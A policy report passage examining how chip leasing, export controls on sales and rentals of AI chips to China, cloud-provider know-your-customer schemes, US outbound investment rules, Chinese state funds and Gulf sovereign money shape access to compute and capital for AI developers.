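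Anthropic could reduce its dependence on these suppliers by raising its own money. It told investors that the proceeds of its share sale could give it more freedom to choose equipment and sources of finance. As its finances strengthen, it has less need for Broadcom to back loans.

### Do AI laws count leased chips?

Lenders, suppliers and developers all have good commercial reasons to use an SPV, so a developer's use of one is no evidence that it wants to evade regulation. Lenders get a claim on particular chips and a particular stream of rent, and they can judge both without valuing the rest of the developer's business. The supplier can cap its losses, and the developer pays lower interest. Airlines have long leased aircraft through similar companies for much the same reasons.

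The arrangement can still matter if a law applies only to developers above a certain size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of who owns the chips. The strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

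The law counts a company as a developer's affiliate if either controls the other or the same owner controls both. Suppose a laboratory earns $100 million and a sister company earns $450 million. Their combined revenue passes the threshold, so the laboratory cannot avoid the strictest duties by moving its sales into the sister company. An SPV owned by independent investors would not normally count, even if the laboratory rented all of its chips. This makes no practical difference for Anthropic, whose own revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

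A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could rent or buy enough chips to train a leading model and still fall below the revenue threshold. California would require it to report serious safety incidents, but not to publish the plan required of companies above the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses a similar $500 million revenue test. Legislators originally passed it with a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which could have covered such a laboratory.

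The European Union's AI Act avoids the problem by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That presumption does not depend on the developer's revenue or on who owns the chips.

Leasing would matter most under a law that counted spending. Suppose a law covered any developer that spent more than $10 billion a year on AI equipment. It would cover a company that bought $30 billion of chips in one year but not one that rented the same chips for $7 billion a year, even if the law counted rent. Nor would it cover the SPV that bought the chips, because the SPV develops no AI. California's legislature dealt with this in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have valued the computing used to train a model at average cloud prices, whether the developer bought its chips, leased them or received them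 free.

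## Can access to chips and cloud computing be withheld?

A developer with plenty of money still needs somebody to sell or rent it chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem for his company, but the American ban on advanced chips was a problem. The United States has restricted sales of those chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies that rent such chips abroad.

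### Why chips are easier to withhold than software

Chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to hand over, whereas a developer can copy an algorithm or a trained model and send it abroad in minutes. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Officials can also measure computing power, so they can set a limit and check whether a developer has exceeded it.

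Few companies can supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. American export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the United States can block foreign companies from selling them.

Sastry and colleagues also describe the limits of this approach. A control on large amounts of computing would miss developers who use better algorithms to train the same model with fewer chips, as well as some dangerous specialised models that need little computing.

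A supplier can refuse to sell chips, refuse to rent them out, or supply more to favoured developers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) notes that the United States cannot take back an exported chip or control what its owner does with it. A cloud company, by contrast, can see how much computing each customer uses and can cut a customer off. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese customers partly for that reason, and partly because they thought it would cost American companies business and push China towards its own suppliers.

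A chipmaker that favours some developers slows the others without stopping them. Suppose it can produce a million chips a year, and two developers want 600,000 each. If the chipmaker fills one order completely, the other developer gets 400,000 and probably finishes its next model later. A government could use this method to put a more careful developer ahead, but it would have to judge which developer is more careful. The method also stops working once there are enough chips for everyone.

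### Selling chips to China

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which remained off-limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began deciding each licence application for the H200 and similar chips separately, instead of presuming it would refuse.

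Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for exporting the chips to China. A laboratory in the United States must test them, and Chinese buyers must follow screening procedures. Exports cannot reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China cannot exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. The last two conditions favour American developers while still allowing sales to their Chinese competitors.

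BIS approved far more chips than Chinese companies received. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Records that a House committee released in November show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

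Much of the resistance to H200 sales in China came from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had permission to buy the chips but held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese chips. It also reportedly feared that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they have to pass through the United States so that Washington can collect its 25% tariff.

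Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, covering the H200 and related products. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Financial Express reported that by then about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, though several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The $2.4 billion cannot have paid for all the chips in Hong Kong, because they would then have been $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia may have sold many of them in other quarters, or not yet counted them as sold.

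### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent the chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand met the demand for rented chips. In a January 2025 podcast, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, which he said was about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said that much of this expansion was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

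In May 2025, BIS had already warned suppliers to look out for data centres that train models for Chinese companies, because the models might have military uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But the guidance did not ban this work, and a data centre's operator could still conclude that a customer's work was harmless.

A more direct rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The operator also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Data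 centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. About 750 H100 or H200 chips would reach it, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The rule therefore covers customers that rent far too few chips to train a leading model quickly.

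BIS exempted computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. This could weaken the rule, just as a restricted grant can free a developer's own money for other uses. A Chinese company that rents foreign chips for its recommendations can use more of its chips at home to train models, and an inspector at the foreign data centre would find no violation.

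BIS may not have had the authority to issue all of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS now argues that some rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, a position that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

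The government also seems to have been divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's own document, attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to have the rule at all.

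### What would cloud companies have to know about their customers?

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that American cloud companies check the identity of anyone renting enough computing to train a frontier model, as banks have to do with their customers. The government would set the threshold as a total number of operations and revise it as training became more efficient. Cloud companies could estimate the total from their bills, because they charge by the chip-hour. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in 100 days.

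A cloud company would verify the identity of any customer above the threshold, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would report customers that fit the government's description of high risk, and the government could then tell the company to deny them access. Cloud companies would also need to cooperate, since a customer could otherwise stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several of them. Egan and Heim asked the government to explain how competitors could share information about customers without breaking antitrust law.

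The new export rule contains parts of this scheme, but only for computing outside the United States and mainly to keep it from Chinese companies.

| Step | Egan and Heim's proposal | American rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Total operations, set to catch frontier training | Computing power equal to about 750 H100 chips |
| Identity check | Any customer above the threshold | Whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to companies from restricted countries |
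| Records | Kept by the cloud company | Chip suppliers keep evidence of the data centre's checks |
| Reports | High-risk customers | Exempt chip shipments to five countries, and exempt recommender systems |
| Suspension | The government can have a customer cut off | The data centre needs a licence to serve the customer |

The rule makes it risky for a supplier not to ask questions. If a foreign data centre won't say enough about its customers, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier can count as knowing about a forbidden use if it is aware that such use is highly probable. The supplier also has to check beyond its direct customer. Katten's *Commerce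 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or provides models for a Chinese company.

No government is known to have enacted the whole scheme. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers, keep records and be able to shut down those customers' work. The European Union requires developers to report models above its threshold, which relies more on developers' honesty than reports from cloud companies would.

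### Getting chips through other companies

American public records and legal guidance describe three main ways in which a restricted developer can get computing from somebody else.

| Route | Does American law forbid it? | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Resale through intermediaries | Yes, if the chips go to a restricted buyer without a licence | Licences for sales to five countries; proposed checks on where chips are |
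| Rental from foreign data centres | Above the threshold, unless the data centre has a licence; BIS and the industry disagree about the law before November 2026 | Checks on customers and their owners |
| Use of a foreign affiliate | Yes, without a licence, if the affiliate's ultimate parent is in a restricted country | Checks on indirect ownership and control |

The five countries that face a licence requirement are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks buyers are especially likely to divert chips. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip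 imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reported. These disclosures could help officials find chips that a data centre bought but never installed.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. This would make resale easier to detect, but it would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where its owner said it was.

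The best-documented criminal cases involve resale. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash during the wider investigation.

A month earlier, federal prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China. They alleged that 400 A100 chips had got through and that law enforcement had stopped later shipments of newer models. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, but not the company itself. According to the indictment, the three helped sell about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East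 Asia and diverted many of them to China.

The resale that Hao Global admitted was small compared with the sales BIS approved. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, or 0.6% of the 879,000 BIS licensed in six months. The Super Micro case, if prosecutors prove it, would be much larger. Neither case shows how many chips reached China undetected.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

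DeepSeek's early success is evidence both for and against the controls, though it is often cited as proof that they failed. The company reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and that the final run cost about $5.6 million. It had clearly learned to get more out of limited hardware. But it still used American chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which the United States blocked in October 2023.

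Moving to Chinese chips has been harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a later model on Huawei's Ascend chips but gone back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. The failure delayed the model. Huawei also had trouble making enough chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. His bureau later approved more than four times as many American chips for China.

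The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries of the H200 even before Nvidia stopped shipping it. This reluctance could mean that Chinese chips had become good enough by 2026, or that the government was willing to slow its developers down for a few years to build up its own chip industry. The large amount of computing that Chinese companies rented abroad fits the second explanation better, since they would have had less reason to rent American chips if equally good ones were available at home.

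The rental rule could therefore have a larger effect than the sales restrictions did when renting was still an easy alternative. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the next year, The Vanguard USA reported. If that is even roughly right, Chinese customers had been relying on foreign data centres for a great deal of computing. But the estimate dates from the week the rule came out, and BIS could soften the effect by granting licences.

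Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not affect the company's total revenue because other customers were waiting for its newest chips. A supplier with more orders than it can fill loses little by turning one customer away, so its threat to do so is more believable. If demand for AI chips fell, Nvidia would have much more reason to lobby against the rule.

In the earlier model, the controls reduced r, the share of lost computing that Chinese developers could replace, but did not bring it close to zero. They probably delayed those developers while also giving China a stronger reason to make its own chips. If China succeeds, American refusals will matter much less. The United States has also tried to limit the use of Chinese chips, warning companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. That warning can deter a data centre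 that also buys from Nvidia, but it has little effect on Chinese companies that already cannot buy from Nvidia.

### Could a cloud company restrain an American developer?

A cloud company can refuse an American customer even when no export rule requires it to. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying that Parler had failed to remove violent posts as its contract required. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host.

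A frontier developer would find it harder to switch cloud companies, because few have enough chips to take it on. A cloud company could use that leverage to write a safety condition into the contract. For example, it might let a developer use 20,000 chips freely but require an outside safety test before the developer used 100,000 in one training run. The cloud company could enforce the limit itself, since it controls how many machines the developer can use.

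The cloud company would know less about what the developer was doing with its computers. Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit in September 2025, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said that it had not looked at the customer's data during its review. A developer would be unwilling to let a cloud company inspect its unreleased models, particularly if that company sold competing ones, so the contract would probably have to name an independent evaluator to inspect them.

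The cloud company, like a guarantor of leased chips, would have to ask for the condition before the developer signed. If it later cut the developer off without a term allowing it to, the developer could sue for breach of contract.

Developers that use several cloud companies can turn to another if one becomes too demanding. The cloud companies could prevent this by all adopting the same condition, but an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer may violate antitrust law, even if its purpose is safety. A law that imposed the condition on every cloud company would avoid the antitrust problem. It would not cover developers such as Google, which designs its own chips and trains its models in its own data centres, unless it also applied to computing that a company supplies to itself.

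## Can a government cut foreign developers off from capital?

Since January 2025 the United States has had an outbound investment control, a rule that forbids a country's investors to fund specified foreign companies or requires them to report such investments. The rule is meant to support controls on chips, which would achieve less if American investors could pay for a Chinese developer's engineers and its purchases of Chinese chips. But Chinese developers can also get money from their own government and from the Gulf, and American venture capitalists had mostly left China before the rule took effect.

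### How the American rule works

The U.S. Treasury published the rule in November 2024. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. American companies must take all reasonable steps to stop foreign companies they control from making a banned investment. An American executive at a foreign fund may not approve a banned investment, but can stay out of the decision and leave it to colleagues.

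The rule covers investments in companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology and are either based in China, Hong Kong or Macau or at least half owned by people or companies from there. Buying shares, forming a joint venture and making a loan that converts into shares all count as investments. An ordinary loan at a fixed interest rate does not, unless it comes with something like a share of the profits or a board seat.

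The rule bans some AI investments and only requires investors to report others. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing both categories with a single ban.

| | Rule in force since January 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned because of training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | Any amount |
| Banned because of purpose | Systems meant for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Any purpose |
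| Allowed but reportable | More than 10²³ operations, or uses such as cybersecurity and controlling robots | None |
| Not covered | Smaller systems with none of these uses | Companies that only use someone else's model internally |

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations could miss important models. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token (a piece of text) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so V3 needed roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. If DeepSeek had no larger model and no banned purpose, an American who bought shares in it would only have had to report the purchase.

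Investors have until 30 days after a deal closes to report it. The Treasury can therefore use the reports to see where money is going, but not to stop an investment beforehand.

Americans may also buy publicly traded shares and invest through index funds, as long as they get no more than the usual rights of a small shareholder. An investor in a private fund is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises in a contract not to use that investor's money for a covered deal. This promise has the same weakness as any condition on money that the recipient can move around. The fund could put the American's money into a French company and use a Saudi investor's money for the Chinese developer.

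The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the deal. A wilful violation can also bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, and the Treasury can force an investor to sell a banned stake. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 over a subsidiary's unreported $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company. The law firm Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) called this the programme's first enforcement action. The fine was more than twice the investment, so failing to report even a small deal can cost more than the deal itself.

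### What Congress changed

The original programme rested on an executive order, which a later president could have revoked. Congress wrote it into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The act added hypersonic weapons and supercomputing to the technologies covered, and extended the programme to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the act also required the Treasury to create a way for investors to ask confidentially whether a deal is banned.

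Very little of this has taken effect. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) explains that the act depends on new Treasury regulations, due by 13 March 2027. The Treasury published its draft, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), in October and asked for comments by 7 December. The old rule applies until the Treasury finishes the new one.

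Congress also authorised $150 million a year for the programme for two years, but the Treasury still needs an appropriation to receive the money. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) compares the yearly sum with about $45 million in fiscal 2025 for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States.

The flat ban on AI investment goes further than the act required. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's explanation that no single threshold can currently distinguish advanced models and that uses have become harder to separate. The proposal would count companies that build products on another company's model as AI developers, along with makers of self-driving cars. An American venture capitalist could no longer back a Chinese start-up that makes homework software with a language model,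 however little computing it used.

The Treasury would also lose information. Investors must now report stakes in medium-sized Chinese developers, but a complete ban would leave no lawful private deals to report. The ban would be simpler to apply, though, especially since the current rule requires investors to find out how much computing a foreign company has used.

Some parts of the proposal are milder. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists new exceptions for bank lending and for underwriting, in which a bank helps a company sell its shares. Investments of up to $50,000 would not need reporting, though the ban would still apply to them. The proposal also drops the old rule's criminal penalties.

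Americans could still buy listed shares, so the ban would mainly affect venture capital and other private deals, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). The exception for listed shares gives Chinese developers a reason to go public earlier. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, each raising more than $500 million. Americans who buy their shares on the exchange can help the companies indirectly by supporting the share price.

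A company can also try to move out of the rule's reach. The American firm Benchmark invested in Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents, and Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the Treasury then struggled to justify its review of the investment. The proposal would cover a company, wherever it is registered, if its main business is in China or a Chinese person can direct its management.

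### How Chinese state funds raise and spend money

A Chinese government guidance fund combines public money with money from state banks, state-owned companies and private investors to back industries the government has chosen. It is usually a partnership in which the government and other investors supply the capital and a professional manager picks the companies. The fund's rules restrict which industries the manager can invest in, and officials may sit on the investment committee or hold a veto.

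Many guidance funds invest through smaller funds, which multiplies the headline amount. Suppose a city puts 1 billion yuan into a guidance fund and state companies add 3 billion. The fund then supplies a quarter of the capital for several smaller funds and asks other investors for the rest. The announced total is 16 billion yuan, one-sixteenth of it from the city, but the smaller funds have that much to invest only if the other investors all pay.

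Researchers at Georgetown University counted 1,741 guidance funds in early 2020. The funds had raised only 4.76 trillion yuan, 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion yuan (about $1.55 trillion), and may not have invested all of it.

When local governments contribute to a fund, they often require it to invest within their own city or province, and the required amount may be one or two times their contribution. A developer can satisfy this by opening an office there, which brings in money but spreads its staff across more places. In January 2025 the central government told local officials not to set up funds just to lure companies from elsewhere and encouraged them to relax these requirements.

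The largest fund for chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Its third round, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion. The finance ministry holds 17% and six big state banks together hold about a third. When they joined, the banks said they expected to spread their payments over up to ten years, so the fund did not have the full amount to spend when it opened.

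| Fund or project | Announced | Paid or invested |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third round (2024) | 344 billion yuan | Shareholders pay over several years |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan, mostly from the Big Fund's third round | No public total |
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 1 trillion yuan, including money hoped for from local governments and private investors | 100 billion yuan planned from the central government |
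| City funds' investments in Zhipu (March 2025) | At least 1.8 billion yuan | Announced as completed investments |
| Wuhan Hongxin chip factory | 128 billion yuan | 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019 |

Adding the Big Fund's third round to the AI fund would count the same money twice. Even if its shareholders paid in full, the third round would equal about 40% of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026.

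Chinese state money has reached both chip makers and AI developers. In 2020 the Big Fund's second round agreed to put $1.5 billion into a subsidiary of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and a Shanghai fund agreed to add $750 million. In January 2025 the United States put the AI developer Zhipu on its export blacklist, which under the Treasury's rule also made most private American investment in the company illegal. Two months later, state funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu backed Zhipu with 1.8 billion yuan, about $250 million. That amount was useful to a start-up but would not pay for a large data centre.

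State funds can also waste money. In 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities investigated the Big Fund's chief executive and several people involved in managing it. The Wuhan factory ran out of money, and a district government took it over in 2020. The factory never produced chips commercially.

### How local governments borrow outside their budgets

Some of the money that Chinese local governments invest is borrowed. Since 2015, the law has allowed them to borrow only by selling bonds, within limits set by the central government. Many also own local government financing vehicles, which are companies that borrow from banks and sell bonds themselves. These companies' debts do not appear in the local government's official budget or count towards its borrowing limit.

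Suppose a city wants to put 1 billion yuan into a chip fund but has only 200 million to spare. It gives the 200 million to its financing vehicle, which borrows the other 800 million from a bank and invests the full amount. The city's budget shows only the 200 million. If the chip companies fail, the vehicle still owes 800 million, and the city may have to rescue it to protect its own ability to borrow.

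The International Monetary Fund estimated the vehicles' debt at about 60 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, nearly half of China's annual output. The government's figure for hidden local debt was lower, at 14.3 trillion yuan, because it counted only debts it considered local governments responsible for. Most of the money went into roads, housing and land, and nobody has published a reliable total for AI.

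In November 2024 China approved a plan to replace 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt with official bonds over several years, which makes the debt cheaper and easier to see. The government has also banned local officials from taking on new hidden debt to pay for investment funds. If it enforces the ban, cities will have less money for AI companies, particularly since the cities' income from land sales has fallen. The central government can still borrow cheaply, so weak local finances are more likely to change who pays for China's AI industry than to leave it without state money.

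### Gulf money on both sides

Sovereign funds, which invest a state's wealth, could also replace American capital. Those in the Gulf have invested in both American and Chinese developers. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, was joining a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu. The Treasury's rule does not apply to a Saudi fund unless an American controls it or directs the deal.

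Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 to invest in AI, with the state fund Mubadala and the technology company G42 as founding partners. *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) reports that MGX closed its first fund in July 2026 with $49 billion in commitments, above a target of $45 billion. Investors have promised to pay this money when MGX asks for it, so the total does not show how much MGX has invested.

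MGX and its peers have stakes in all three of the large American start-ups.

| Developer | Gulf investors | Known amounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX, from October 2024 | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | A Mubadala company, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX | About $500 million for the Mubadala company's shares in 2024; others not disclosed |
| xAI | MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Humain | $3 billion from Humain; others not disclosed |

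MGX was also one of the first four investors in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with plans to spend $500 billion over four years. The Information reported that MGX planned to contribute about $7 billion.

Anthropic worried about what such investors might ask for. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf money after all. He acknowledged that the prospect of future investment gives a large investor influence, and proposed to limit the risk by accepting money without giving investors control. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 probably weakened that influence further.

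The terms of the Gulf funds' shareholdings are mostly private, but their governments have negotiated publicly for chips. The United Arab Emirates agreed in May 2025 to match new data centres at home by investing in American ones that are at least as large. Yu writes that in July 2026 the Commerce Department linked easier chip access for the UAE to these commitments. He cautions that paying for a data centre does not determine who can use it, who sets the prices or whose rules govern the data.

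### Can the United States refuse foreign money?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review a purchase that gives a foreigner control of an American business. If the business works with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data, CFIUS can also review a smaller stake that comes with a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions. It can demand conditions on a deal, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

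CFIUS would normally have no authority over a Gulf fund's purchase of 2% of a developer in non-voting shares if the fund got no board seat or access to technical information. The developer could still want the fund's money badly enough to listen to its views. CFIUS is better suited to stopping foreigners from controlling a company or obtaining its secrets than to measuring that kind of influence.

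CFIUS has acted against a Gulf investor at least once. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the United States had made Prosperity7 sell its stake in Rain AI, a small chip company that Sam Altman had also backed. Rain had to find other investors, so reviews of inbound investment can deprive American companies of capital too.

The United States can also use access to its market to influence where Gulf funds invest. Under a policy announced in February 2025, investors from friendly countries can get faster reviews if they limit their ties to China and other adversaries. G42 had already sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, by the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. An American outbound rule could not have forced G42 to sell, but the company had more to gain from American chips and partners than from keeping the shares. This approach works only while investors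 have more to gain from access to the United States than from their Chinese investments.

The American rule does not bind European investors either. Before the Treasury finished the rule in 2024, commenters told it that other economies might replace the lost American capital. The Treasury agreed that the policy would work better if allies adopted similar rules, and created an exception for deals involving countries that do. In January 2025 the European Commission asked EU member states to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, but did not ban any.

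### Did the rule reduce American investment?

Most of the fall in American venture investment in China came before the rule. According to Rhodium Group, this investment fell 91%, from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022. President Biden signed the order creating the programme in August 2023, and the rule took effect in January 2025.

Investors had many other reasons to leave. China cracked down on its technology companies from late 2020 and made it harder for them to list in New York, where American investors had often sold their shares. Its pandemic controls and slower growth reduced expected profits further. Members of Congress had proposed controls on outbound investment by 2021, so some investors may also have left because they expected a ban. The policy would have caused that part of the fall, even though the rule came later.

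A comparison with investments the rule does not cover would help separate these causes. Suppose American investors made 100 deals in Chinese AI companies before the rule and 40 afterwards. If their deals in Chinese consumer brands fell by half over the same period, AI deals might have fallen to 50 anyway. The rule would then explain 10 of the 60 lost deals. The estimate would be too high if investors had lost interest in AI for some other reason, and too low if fear of future controls had also reduced investment in consumer brands.

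The reports the Treasury received give a rough indication of how little investment remained. Before the rule took effect, the Treasury estimated that it would receive 318 a year. It received about 100 in the first 21 months, or about 57 a year. The estimate was deliberately high, because the Treasury had raised the number of deals in its data to allow for missing ones. The low count could mean that the rule deterred investors, that they had already left, or that some failed to report.

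American money was once more important. The Georgetown researchers found that between 2015 and 2021, American investors took part in 17% of investments in Chinese AI companies. Those deals accounted for 37% of the money raised, but some of that came from other investors.

In the earlier model's terms, the funder's share and the difficulty of replacing it both now look low for the best-known Chinese developers. Suppose Americans would have supplied 10 of every 100 dollars, and the developer replaces 80% of that at an extra cost of 20 cents per dollar. It loses 3.6 dollars, which is the 2 dollars it doesn't replace plus 1.6 dollars in extra cost on the other 8. It also can't recover the American money by delaying a model or accepting a safety test, because the rule has no provision for restoring it in return. The policy can therefore slow a Chinese developer by leaving it with less money, but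 it gives the developer no reason to be more careful.

### Can state money replace an investor's expertise?

The case for the rule rests partly on the help that investors provide along with money. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Much-Anticipated Proposed Rule On Executive Order* (2024) describes the rule's target as investments that bring "intangible benefits" as well as capital. An experienced investor can help a start-up hire managers, find customers and attract other investors. A developer that replaces all the lost money might still lack this help.

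There is good evidence that investors' involvement helps start-ups. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2016) studied American start-ups after new airline routes made it quicker for their existing investors to visit. The companies went on to produce about 3% more patents, and more of them went public or were acquired. The investors had already chosen these companies, so the result is hard to attribute to their skill at picking start-ups. But the effect on patents was small, and Chinese investors could visit Chinese start-ups just as easily.

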